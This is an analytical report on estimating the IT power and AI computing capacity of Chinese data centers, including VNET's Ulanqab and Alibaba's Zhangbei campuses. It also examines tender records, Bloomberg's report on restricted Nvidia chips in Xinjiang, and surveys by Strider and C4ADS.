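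The projection also assumes that the five additional buildings will be larger than the first four, since each would need about 96 MW to take the campus from 221 to 700 MW. If they only matched the average of the first four, the campus would reach about 500 MW. Morningstar's *VNET Group Inc* puts VNET's wholesale capacity under construction across all its sites at 585 MW in June 2026. The additional 479 MW would be more than four fifths of that, which is possible but would leave little for VNET's other campuses.

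### What VNET reports to investors

As a listed company, VNET regularly publishes figures on how much capacity its customers use, which outsiders lack for Huawei's campus. At the end of 2025, its wholesale business, which serves large customers, had 889 MW in service, of which customers were using 623 MW (VNET, 2026). The release has no separate figure for Ulanqab, but the company-wide totals limit what could have happened there. The table adds figures from VNET's results for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

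| Date | In service, all VNET wholesale sites | Used by customers, all sites | Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 674 MW | 511 MW | 0 MW |
| September 30, 2025 | 783 MW | 582 MW | 38 MW |
| December 31, 2025 | 889 MW | 623 MW | 221 MW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1,007 MW | 744 MW | 221 MW |

In the second half of 2025, VNET's capacity in service grew by 215 MW nationwide, while Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab alone grew by 221 MW. Closures elsewhere can hardly explain the difference, because VNET delivered 404 MW over the whole year and its total rose by 403 MW. VNET may have put Building 1 in service before July, since its structure was complete in April. Ulanqab would then account for 183 of the 215 MW. Alternatively, the cooling model may overestimate capacity. At the lower end of the model's usual error, a factor of 1.4, the four buildings would have about 158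 MW. The 221 MW estimate is compatible with the filings, but they suggest that the true figure is unlikely to be much higher.

Customers' use across all VNET sites rose by only 112 MW in the same six months, which casts more doubt on the dates. Even if the entire increase was in Ulanqab, only about half of the 221 MW was in use at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of computing to power, that would be about 62,000 H100e instead of 123,000. More could have been in use if customers had given up a lot of space elsewhere, but VNET's established sites stayed more than 90% full.

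New VNET sites fill slowly. The company classes its wholesale sites as "mature" if at least 80% of their capacity is used and "ramp-up" if less is used. At the end of 2025, mature sites were 93.1% used and ramp-up sites were 31.7% used. Together with the totals, those rates imply that ramp-up sites had about 333 MW of capacity, of which customers used about 106 MW. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, puts the time to fill a hall at 12 months and VNET's unused capacity at 330 MW in November 2026.

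VNET had contracts for 95.3% of its capacity in service at the end of 2025, so most of the unused space already had a customer who had not yet started using it. Use across the company grew by 233 MW in the year to June 2026, just enough to fill Ulanqab's four buildings if nearly all the growth was there. If the buildings took 12 months to fill, they would have been full by about September 2026. Epoch AI's 221 MW is therefore more plausible for December 2026 than for December 2025. VNET may also count capacity as "utilized" when customers pay for it, even if their servers draw less power.

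In its results, VNET attributed most of the growth in use to "N-OR Campus 01" in the third quarter of 2025 and to "N-OR Campus 02A" in the fourth. The timing fits Ulanqab, but VNET does not explain its site codes. According to the company's results for the third quarter of 2024 (Stockwatch, 2024), a data center called N-OR06 was already gaining customers. No building in Ulanqab was complete at that time, so N-OR probably covers a wider area than this campus. It would be a mistake to treat the N-OR figures as Ulanqab's without better evidence.

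### Why ByteDance is only a guess

Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the user of the campus and the owner of its chips, and labels both "speculative", its lowest level of confidence. It earlier listed VNET as the chip owner and labeled that "confident", according to a September 2026 copy of its data published by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows the switch to ByteDance on October 30.

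The change makes sense even if the name is wrong, because VNET's customers place their own servers in its buildings. VNET would normally own the halls and the cooling, while a tenant would own the chips. The campus also seems to have been built for AI developers, since VNET has described it as oriented toward large language models and as handling requests related to training. That would suit ByteDance, but also several other Chinese companies.

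VNET's public statements do not establish who uses its buildings. It described the buyer of 345 MW in the second quarter of 2026 only as a "leading cloud service provider". Morningstar names Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud as examples of VNET's large customers. It does not mention ByteDance, but its list is not meant to be complete. Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the top 20 customers bring in 59.4% of revenue, so a single large tenant could be very important to VNET without being named.

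The evidence is stronger that ByteDance wants computing power somewhere in the region. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, took part in a group of 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan that Inner Mongolia signed in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. None of this shows that ByteDance uses VNET's buildings.

The computing estimate also depends on who the tenant is. Epoch AI assumes that the campus runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Globaia's copy lists 161,296 of them. *VNET secures 40MW data center order from leading internet company* (2025) reports that an unnamed customer would use "domestic chips" at VNET's campus in Gu'an, near Beijing. But that is another campus, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. If the tenant in Ulanqab had filled the same 221 MW with the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI assumes for Alibaba, the campus would have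 about 42,000 H100e, a third of the current estimate.

### New chillers and unmelted snow in Zhangbei

Alibaba owns the Zhangbei campus, and Epoch AI considers the company the likely user as well. Mapping the campus is difficult because Alibaba has been refitting buildings there. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* starts with groundwork around Buildings 1 to 4 in May 2024, while Globaia's copy starts with the installation of new chillers on Buildings 1 to 3 that July. Both describe the later work on Buildings 4 to 6 as an upgrade.

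Replacing the chillers is expensive, and the most likely reason is that the new servers give off more heat than the old ones. That supports the idea that Alibaba converted ordinary cloud halls for AI. A refit is also harder to date than a new building, whose roof and walls show how far construction has come. A refitted building may look complete throughout the work, and Alibaba could keep old servers running in one part while it prepared another.

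By September 17, 2025, the new chillers on Buildings 1 to 3 looked fully installed, and power lines connected the campus to a large substation. Epoch AI inferred that the three buildings were running, with 85 MW of IT power. The chillers on Buildings 4 to 6 were almost in place, and construction equipment was still nearby.

An image from late December shows more direct evidence of operation. Snow had settled in the fan openings of some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5. A working chiller blows out warm air, which would melt the snow, so Epoch AI concluded that the snowy units were off and that others were running. This reveals little about the servers below. Some chillers could be idle even in a full building, because operators install spares in case one fails and a data center needs less cooling in a Hebei winter than in July.

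Epoch AI counted Buildings 4 to 6 as operating from January 3, 2026, which doubled its estimate to 169 MW. It had only two high-resolution images of the campus, the later one taken less than two weeks before that date. Half of the estimated capacity therefore depends on Epoch AI expecting the work to finish soon after the image. If it had allowed three months after the image, as it does for VNET, it would have counted the buildings from late March. The difference hardly matters by December 2026 unless Alibaba left the halls partly empty.

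The estimate also assumes that all 169 MW goes to AI. For Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI attributes about 44% of the IT power to leading AI chips, based on the types of computing that Amazon rents out there. Zhangbei is also a cloud company's campus. Its new chillers make a higher share likely, but at 44%, 74 MW would go to AI and the computing estimate would fall from 32,000 to 14,000 H100e.

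### How 169 MW becomes 32,000 H100e

Alibaba's Zhangbei campus has almost exactly as much IT power as Huawei's Horinger campus but, according to Epoch AI's figures, well under half the computing power.

| Campus | IT power | Computing power | H100e per MW | Assumed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 557 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 | Ascend 910C, some 910B |
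| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 189 | Nvidia H20 |

Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China with much lower computing speed to comply with US export rules. Globaia's copy has 213,211 of them at Zhangbei. Dividing 169 MW by that number gives 0.79 kW per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment. Each H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e, so:

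213,211 × 0.15 ≈ 32,000 H100e

Zhangbei's total is low because an H20 uses a little over half as much power as Epoch AI allows for an Ascend 910C at VNET but has only a fifth of the speed. Zhangbei could still be useful for AI, because H100-equivalents measure only peak computing speed. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, and memory often limits how quickly a model can produce answers, so the H20 is better at running models than the figure of 0.15 suggests.

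The assumption is reasonable because H20s were on sale in China while Alibaba was refitting the campus, and Alibaba's cloud business competes with Huawei's, which gives it a reason to avoid Huawei's chips. But images cannot confirm it, and Alibaba also designs its own AI chips. The table below keeps the power at 169 MW and changes the chip, using the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for other sites.

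| Chip | Site used for the power figure | Power per chip, with overheads | Zhangbei's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei | 0.79 kW | 32,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Horinger, Building 6 | 1.78 kW | 46,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Horinger, newer buildings | 1.57 kW | 82,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | VNET | 1.37 kW | 94,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 1.39 kW | 122,000 H100e |

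The 910C is the most realistic alternative, and it would give Zhangbei 2.6 to 2.9 times the computing power of the original estimate. The 950DT arrived too late for halls that opened in January 2026, although Alibaba could install it later. The H100 row is an upper bound, because US rules bar Nvidia from selling that chip to China. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the cooling model would change the original estimate less, to 23,000 or 45,000 H100e, so identifying the chips at Zhangbei would narrow the estimate more than another satellite image would.

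The two rows for the 910C show a smaller problem. Epoch AI allows about 15% more power for the same chip at Horinger than at VNET, which explains most of the difference between VNET's 557 H100e per megawatt and Horinger's 476. The older 910Bs in one Horinger building explain the rest. With Horinger's allowance, VNET's campus would have about 107,000 H100e. Nothing in the images suggests that VNET's tenant runs its servers more efficiently than Huawei does, so VNET's apparent advantage is probably an artifact of the calculation.

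Huawei's campus in Wuhu shows how much an estimate can change when only the assumed chips change. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had previously assumed about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now assumes a mixture of 910Cs, older 910Bs, newer 950PRs and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. Wuhu is now estimated to have more power than Horinger but about a third less computing capacity.

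Epoch AI no longer assumes that Huawei fills its Wuhu data center with its own chips, though that assumption looked safer than any guess about VNET's tenant. The cost estimates don't help identify which chips a site uses, because Epoch AI applies a uniform cost per watt, which puts Horinger and Zhangbei at the same $6.4 billion.

### What companies have promised in Ulanqab

VNET's campus is one of many data center projects in Ulanqab. By the end of 2025, the city had attracted 84, mostly for AI, with a total planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes workers leaving a cluster of data center construction sites on the city's eastern edge.

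Caixin Global also reports how much electricity Ulanqab's data centers used, a figure rarely available for a single Chinese city. According to the local statistics bureau, internet data services there consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW over the 4,344 hours from January to June, up from about 500 MW. This is evidence that the data centers were operating, which satellite images seldom show.

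The 920 MW includes cooling as well as computing, and ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. If VNET's four buildings had run at full power throughout, they would have used 265 to 310 MW at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. That is around 30% of the city's total and more than half of the year's increase. The statistic is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but other data centers could account for the growth just as easily.

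Envision, a Chinese green technology company, has promised one of the largest campuses. In August 2026, it announced that it had commissioned its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity" (Envision, 2026). Only the first phase exists so far. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* gives the full 2 GW in its headline, but its text puts the first phase at 120 MW, already allocated to two unnamed Chinese technology companies.

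Epoch AI's log lists the campus as operating from November 1, with 118 MW and 48,000 H100e. That is about 6% of the promised capacity. The date is roughly three months after the announcement, so it may be based on the time allowed for installing servers rather than on evidence that the building was running.

Enerdata reports that Envision's target for the full site is one million PFLOPS from up to one million AI chips, or one PFLOPS and 2 kW per chip. The number format is not stated. If it is 8-bit, each chip would be about half as fast as an H100, like Huawei's Ascend 950, and the finished campus would have about 505,000 H100e. That is less than Colossus 2 would provide even if each of its roughly 770,000 chips were only as fast as an H100.

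There is less evidence for DeepSeek's data center. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that the AI developer advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab in April 2026. The advertisements are the only evidence from the company itself, and they suggest a location but don't give the data center's size.

The gigawatt figure comes from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the project. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, summarized that report in July and said partial operation was expected to start at the end of 2027 or in early 2028. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei chips. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek has confirmed neither the order nor the site, and the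 chip model and quantity were undisclosed.

TechNode, also relaying Bloomberg, reports both the number of chips, at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and DeepSeek's intention to use them for running models, not training them. All of these articles rely on Bloomberg and its unnamed sources, so having several of them doesn't make the claim stronger.

The two DeepSeek figures are at least compatible. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 at Horinger implies about 1.8 kW and 0.49 H100e per 950DT. At those rates, 160,000 chips would need about 285 MW of IT power and provide about 78,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger has today. They would fill well under half of a gigawatt site, consistent with TechNode's description of the order as only part of the eventual capacity. TechNode also says the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

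GDS, another foreign-listed Chinese operator, has signed an agreement to invest more than 30 billion yuan in gigawatt-scale clusters in Ulanqab over five years, BTW Media reports. That would pay for about 1.3 GW at the price of China Mobile's contract in Horinger, but only about 360 MW at Epoch AI's standard cost for construction and land. Neither price includes servers, which GDS's customers would normally supply.

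Adding such promises together would give a misleadingly large total. VNET plans to build 10 GW in three clusters by 2036, and the Ulanqab campus is only part of that. Envision's two customers may also have announced AI projects in Inner Mongolia under their own names, and the total would then count the same computing power twice.

### Maps that do not line up

An analyst has to find the right buildings before making any of these estimates, and public listings are often no help. Data Center Map's *VNET Ulanqab Super Intelligent Computing Flagship Base* places VNET's campus only "within Ulanqab" and notes that its exact location is not public. The address Epoch AI gives for Alibaba's campus includes "Yun Calculation", a half-translation of the Chinese for "cloud computing". Searching for the Chinese name is more likely to turn up local notices and news reports.

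*Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN* (Berka, John and Flores Soto, 2026) describes the problems of mapping data centers around Zhangjiakou, the city that administers Zhangbei. On Google's maps, streets sometimes did not line up with the satellite image, and areas around data centers were sometimes blurred. The Chinese service Baidu Maps often had more accurate positions but little information about particular sites. Some Chinese websites and databases were also hard to reach from abroad. The researchers had to combine images, policy documents and manual checks.

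Their observations about maps are more reliable than their power estimate. They put the Zhangjiakou cluster at about 121,000 MW, more than a hundred times the demand of Colossus 2. They compare the cluster with a 40 MW Swiss data center with 10,000 square meters of floor space. The cluster has 55 times as much floor space, which would suggest 2,200 MW, but they appear to have multiplied by 55 twice by mistake, which gives exactly 121,000 MW.

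The streets are misaligned because China requires public maps to use a national coordinate system, GCJ-02, which shifts each position by an amount that varies from place to place and can reach several hundred meters. Satellite images normally use the global system, WGS-84, so coordinates copied from a Chinese map land in the wrong place on the image unless the analyst converts them first. Baidu applies a further shift. The blurred patches could be deliberate, or they could be places where Google has only older or poorer images. Buying a new commercial image is the simplest way to find out.

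In Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, VNET's whole Ulanqab campus fits in a rectangle of about 750 by 670 meters, so an unconverted marker, shifted by a few hundred meters, could fall outside it. The neighboring site could easily be another data center. Epoch AI places VNET's campus in Bayin, and Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* gives the Bayin Industrial Park as part of Envision's address. An analyst who relied on the marker alone could attribute one company's chillers to the other. It is safer to match the shape and number of the buildings to the company's own pictures, and then check that construction in dated satellite images began when the company says it did.

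## Tender records and the planned data centers of Xinjiang and Qinghai

Outsiders can see the buildings at the Ulanqab and Zhangbei campuses but have to guess which chips they contain. Chinese calls for bids, by contrast, may name the chip, the number of servers and the delivery date for a data center that does not exist yet and may never open. The best-known use of such documents is Bloomberg's July 2025 report that companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, and neighboring Qinghai.

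### From registration to acceptance

A company that wants to build a data center in China normally registers the project with the local development and reform commission, the government's planning authority, and some kinds of project also need the commission's approval. The company supplies the project details, and local governments publish basic entries on online investment platforms. Some also publish longer lists of projects they want to promote. The Guizhou Development and Reform Commission's *贵州省2025年重点民间投资项目清单* lists 1,600 private projects in the southwestern province, with each project's location, owner, scale, start and finish dates, planned investment and a contact's phone number.

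Officials then review the project's energy use and environmental effects. Environmental approvals are the closest Chinese equivalent to American air permits, and some are precise. In 2025, the environmental authority of the Thirteenth Division of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary organization that runs cities, farms and companies, approved a power supply for a computing park in Xinxing, in eastern Xinjiang. The approval covers 50 MW of solar panels and a battery that can supply 15 MW for four hours. It gives the coordinates of the solar farm, but an 11.2 km power line connects the farm to the park, so the coordinates don't show where the data center is. The capacity of the panels may also differ greatly from the power the data center needs.

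Public bodies post tenders and contract awards on government procurement websites, while state-owned firms use public tender platforms or their own portals. One data center can produce separate tenders for the building, the power system, the servers and the maintenance. A listed company that wins a contract may also have to disclose the award to investors. The Shanghai-listed contractor Chengdi Xiangjiang (2025) reported that a subsidiary and its partner had won a 492 million yuan contract for the power system of a China Mobile data center in Ningbo, with the work to be finished in 70 days. It warned investors that unforeseen events could prevent completion. An award for power equipment is good evidence that a building is going ahead, but it provides no information about the chips.

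The last step is acceptance, when the buyer confirms that the supplier has delivered what the contract required. In a 5.18 million yuan contract for a government cloud, for example, the Changzhou Big Data Administration (2024) agreed to pay 30% after signing and to make the next payment only after the project passed acceptance. Because payment depends on acceptance, an acceptance notice is much stronger evidence of installed equipment than an award.

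### One call for bids, line by line

In 2026, the Guangxi Zhuang Autonomous Region Information Center, a government body in southern China, published a draft call for bids to supply AI computing services. The document is routine and covers a small amount of computing, measured in PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS).

| Entry | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Project number GXZC2026-G3-001027-GLZB | A reference for finding the later award and contract |
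| Purchase of "intelligent computing services" | The center wants to use computing power, so the supplier may own the servers and keep them elsewhere |
| Bid deadline in 2026, with the month and day left blank | The formal call had not yet gone out |
| Total budget of 71,964,900 yuan | A ceiling, since bidders may ask for less |
| Lot 1: at least 354 PFLOPS (FP16) and 500 TB of storage, for up to 41,940,000 yuan | About 358 Nvidia H100s or 470 Ascend 910Cs would be enough |
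| Lot 2: at least 35 PFLOPS (FP16) and 640 TB of storage, for up to 15,224,900 yuan | About 35 H100s would be enough |
| Contract period: "see the procurement requirements" | The notice alone does not give a price per year |

The two lots total 57,164,900 yuan, so at least one more lot must account for the remaining 14.8 million yuan. The center states the number format, FP16, which many Chinese sources omit. Even so, if a supplier could quote the doubled speeds that assume sparsity, about 180 H100s would meet the requirement for Lot 1.

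The price is a poor guide to the hardware. The budget is about 118,000 yuan per PFLOPS for Lot 1 and about 435,000 for Lot 2, nearly four times as much, presumably because storage and software make up more of the second lot. Dividing either lot's budget by a standard price per chip could therefore give a badly wrong chip count.

Other buyers specify their hardware more precisely. A 2026 specification from Guangxi Government Procurement is for servers with four Huawei Atlas 300I Duo accelerator cards each. Tsinghua University, in an undated specification for six servers, named no chip but required at least 312 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, 19.5 TFLOPS at 32-bit precision and 80 GB of memory per card. These figures match Nvidia's A100, which the United States restricted in 2022. A search for "Nvidia" or "A100" would miss the Tsinghua document.

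### Bloomberg's 39 data centers

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* analyzed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Together, the developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. Both chips needed an export license from the US government, which had not granted any.

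Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives the fullest account of the numbers. Bloomberg estimated that the projects would need more than 14,000 servers. At eight chips per server, 115,000 chips would fill 14,375 servers, so the reporters may have counted servers in the documents and multiplied by eight. One of the larger developers, the Tianjin energy company Nyocor, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers.

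About 70% of the planned computing power was to go into a single compound in Yiwu County, part of the city of Hami in eastern Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware converts this to around 80,500 chips, which would give the compound about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. The chips would need about 112 MW of IT power at 1.39 kW per H100, the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 1. Satellite images of the cooling equipment could therefore show whether the compound had reached its planned size.

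Bloomberg confirmed a data center construction site in the desert on the edge of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. A large solar power tower had also gone up in the area. Eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled, so reporters could not establish what the data center would contain.

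The documents did not explain how the companies would obtain the chips. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Officials' estimates of how many were in China varied widely. Two senior Biden administration officials put the total at around 25,000, according to *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*. If they were right, the Yiwu compound would have needed three times that total.

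Nvidia replied that building data centers with unofficial or used parts was risky and impractical, and that it did not support or repair restricted products. The company has an interest in saying so, because evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead to tighter controls on its sales. Its argument is still reasonable for the Yiwu compound, since operators usually rely on Nvidia's specialists to connect tens of thousands of chips, but it is less convincing for a project with 2,000 chips, like Nyocor's first phase.

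Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. The Asia Business Daily's headline still described the plan as a purchase, although the article questioned whether China could get the chips. RCR Wireless reported that by June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. The other 32 may have had only an approval.

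Companies may have had reasons to name the best chips even if they were unsure of getting them. Xinjiang offered investors a 20% discount on electricity, and an ambitious plan could help a developer secure land and official support. The approvals are therefore good evidence that companies wanted H100s and H200s, but weak evidence that they had a supplier.

### Smaller purchases and one very large tender

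Some Chinese buyers did get these chips, but in much smaller numbers. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025) carries a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s, and researchers at several institutions described training a model on four. A paper that reports an experiment on particular chips is better evidence than a tender, because the researchers must have had access to the chips. But they may have rented the chips, which could have been in another country.

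Reuters also found larger orders whose outcome is unknown. A firm owned by the government of Binhai County, in eastern China, sought 48 servers with 384 H200s. In Hubei, Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology planned to spend 307 million yuan on a project with 128 H200 servers for the state carrier China Unicom.

The most ambitious was in Xinjiang, where a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan issued a tender in June 2025 for a 20,000 PFLOPS computing hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards and 4,500 servers fitted with Huawei Ascend 910Cs. These figures are inconsistent. The H200s would provide about 7,900 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. If each Huawei server had eight chips, the servers would provide another 27,000, more than the hub's stated total. Perhaps there are fewer chips in each server, or the tender counts chips as servers, or the total covers only a first phase. An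 analyst who used the equipment list would get a very different estimate from one who used the headline figure.

### What has opened in Yiwu

Local reports from 2026 show that the compound in Yiwu exists and is partly in use, though it is much smaller than planned. Yu (2026), writing for Xinjiang Daily, describes a completed computing center there, the Tianshan Smart Valley Advanced Computing Cluster, with a planned capacity of more than 60,000 PFLOPS. At the end of January 2026, 17 computing companies had moved into the surrounding zone. They had 7,500 PFLOPS in use and were connecting another 14,500.

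By April, Yiwu had 21,000 PFLOPS in operation, according to Guangming Daily (2026). That is close to the sum of Yu's two figures, so companies may have finished connecting the new equipment in less than three months. Or officials may have started counting equipment before customers could use it. In May, the head of a local digital development bureau told Xinhua that machines were "waiting for" people, meaning that the equipment had arrived but the technical and sales staff were not in place (*Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026).

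None of the three reports gives the number format for the 21,000 PFLOPS. Yiwu has about 21,200 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, or about 10,600 if it is for 8-bit. That is between an eighth and a quarter of Bloomberg's figure for the compound. The lower estimate is safer because all three reports come from state media, which rely on officials who want to attract investors.

The reports do not identify the chips in Yiwu either. Xinhua says that northwestern China has deployed Huawei and other domestic AI chips at scale, but its example is in Gansu. Restricted Nvidia chips probably do not supply most of Yiwu's capacity. If they did, and the 16-bit reading were right, Yiwu would have most of the 25,000 banned chips that the two US officials believed were in China. A smaller number of restricted chips in Yiwu would be hard to rule out.

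The legal position has also changed since Bloomberg's investigation. Washington has allowed exports of the H200, while Beijing has limited imports and let only a few important AI developers buy it, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that the H200s that reached Chinese buyers in 2026 may not be on the mainland. An H200 listed in a late 2026 tender might therefore be legal, whereas one in a 2024 approval pointed to smuggling.

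The gap between planned and operating capacity is about as wide in Tuoli County, in western Xinjiang, as in Yiwu. Yu found that companies had registered projects totaling 75,000 PFLOPS there by early 2026, but only 12,500 were running. Local officials expected 30,000 by the end of the year. In January, builders broke ground on a further 16,000 PFLOPS, costing about 2.2 billion yuan, according to Seetao's *Xinjiang Tacheng Intelligent Computing Center starts construction* (2026).

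That budget comes to about 137,500 yuan per PFLOPS, which allows a rough check on the chips. The Xiaogan project would cost about 303,000 yuan per PFLOPS at 16-bit precision if each of its H200 servers has eight chips. Tuoli's developer has therefore either planned for much cheaper chips or stated the capacity in a number format that makes it look twice as large.

Converting petaflops to electricity is also risky. ECNS's *Xinjiang harnesses green energy strengths to build new computing power hub* (2026) cites an industry estimate that one petaflop uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 100 kW. An H100 provides roughly one petaflop at 16-bit precision and draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the other equipment. At ECNS's rate, Yiwu would need 2.1 GW, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. The estimate may refer to older hardware or a much more precise number format, but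 it is useless for AI data centers.

### Counting sites by search term

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, used public records to survey AI data centers across China. Strider sells strategic intelligence, and SCSP is an American nonprofit that works to strengthen US competitiveness in AI. Strider searched for Chinese-owned facilities announced before March 2025 that Chinese sources called "intelligent computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and described as serving AI. It found 207 and classed 106 as operational and 101 as announced.

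The search terms include supercomputing centers, which mainly serve scientific research. Three of the "operational AI data centers" opened in 2010 or 2011, before modern AI chips existed, and two of the sites are outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines. The search could also miss a private campus whose owner calls it a cloud data center, as Alibaba does in Zhangbei. A researcher at an institute affiliated with the Chinese government counted more than 250 centers built or under construction by mid-2024, so Strider's list is probably incomplete despite its broad definition.

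Strider's total of more than 750 EFLOPS is less reliable than its count of sites. The total consists of about 395 EFLOPS at announced sites and 350 at operational ones. Strider classed a site as operational if any part was running, and it used the maximum planned capacity for projects built in phases. Under these rules, Yiwu would have counted as more than 60 EFLOPS of operational capacity in January 2026, when companies there were using 7.5. The 350 EFLOPS is therefore closer to the operational sites' planned capacity than to the capacity they have running.

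The total also mixes number formats, because Strider could not consistently tell which one each site used. Strider acknowledges this and explains that many of the sites would take five to ten years to reach full capacity. Even so, the executive summary compares the total with the government's 2025 target for AI computing and describes the total as "well above official targets." Strider and SCSP want the United States to respond more urgently, and a large Chinese total supports that case.

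Their figures on military links need similar care. Strider identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, then added parent companies to reach 856 organizations. It found that 88 of the 856 had at least one tie to the military, the defense industry or a sanctioned entity. A tie could be as limited as being a registered supplier to the military or having a customer on a US restricted list. The figure is useful for deciding which companies to investigate, but it does not mean that the military uses a tenth of China's AI data centers.

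### 420,000 approvals in the Uyghur region

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates conflict and security issues, examined far more documents from a much smaller area. For *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) reviewed about 420,000 projects that the Xinjiang authorities and the XPCC had approved and selected those that mentioned data centers, but she does not say how many there were. She used the documents to trace which companies built and ran data centers for the state and where they used foreign technology.

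The term "data center" covers anything from a server closet to a huge campus, and one of Kondi's two case studies is very small. A vocational school in Yanqi County signed a 796,900 yuan contract for a system that tracks students' meals, movements and curfew compliance. The specification includes 15 facial recognition devices and ten desktop computers with Nvidia graphics cards. The other case study is China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which runs at least four data centers in the region and has contracts with the XPCC.

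The chips in Kondi's documents were all below the threshold for export controls, so the documents don't independently support Bloomberg's investigation, which Kondi cites for restricted chips. They don't contradict it either, because most state purchases in the region are probably ordinary office and surveillance systems, and buyers of restricted chips might have stopped naming them.

C4ADS campaigns for tighter rules. Kondi recommends trade restrictions on China Telecom and mandatory checks on where exported technology ends up, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls on chipmakers to verify that their products reach only authorized buyers. C4ADS has an interest in showing that American technology helps the Chinese state monitor Uyghurs, which may explain why some of the report's wording goes further than the documents. For example, the summary describes American hardware as tracking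 students at the Yanqi school, but the evidence is a contract and its specification, which lists Nvidia and AMD cards as alternatives for one part of the system. Kondi also warns against generalizing from the case studies, which she chose partly for the organizations' links to the security apparatus.

C4ADS's records are best for identifying buyers and contractors, while Bloomberg's are better for planned AI chips. Neither set is enough to determine Xinjiang's total computing power. Strider had to rely on developers' own plans when it tried to estimate a total.

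### One project under several names

A project can easily enter a database twice when sources give its investor different names. On January 16, 2026, the city of Changji in Xinjiang signed an agreement for a "zero carbon" computing park. Seetao's *Xinjiang Changji signs a large zero carbon computing power order* (2026) calls the investor Centrin Data and gives a cost of about 31.4 billion yuan. Seetao's *Gobi "Number Peak" Xinjiang Zero Carbon Computing Power Base Landing* (2026) calls it CICC Data Group and gives a capacity of 1.44 GW. The city, date and land area match, so the two articles almost certainly describe one project. The confusion probably arose because the company's Chinese name begins with the two characters used as the short name of the investment bank CICC.

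Both articles put the site at more than 1,500 acres. The original figure was probably in mu, a Chinese unit equal to about a sixth of an acre, which would make the site about one square kilometer instead of six. An analyst looking for the park in satellite images should expect the smaller area.

Ownership structures can also put one project under several names. China Audit Asia Pacific (2024) describes a computing venture in Karamay, in northern Xinjiang, in which investors fund a partnership that appoints the directors of a separate project company. Two of the parties, Karamay Cloud Computing and the listed company Aoruide, each nominate half the board. The registration might be in the project company's name, the financing in the partnership's and the public disclosure in Aoruide's. Matching addresses, dates and capacities is a safer way to find duplicates than matching names.

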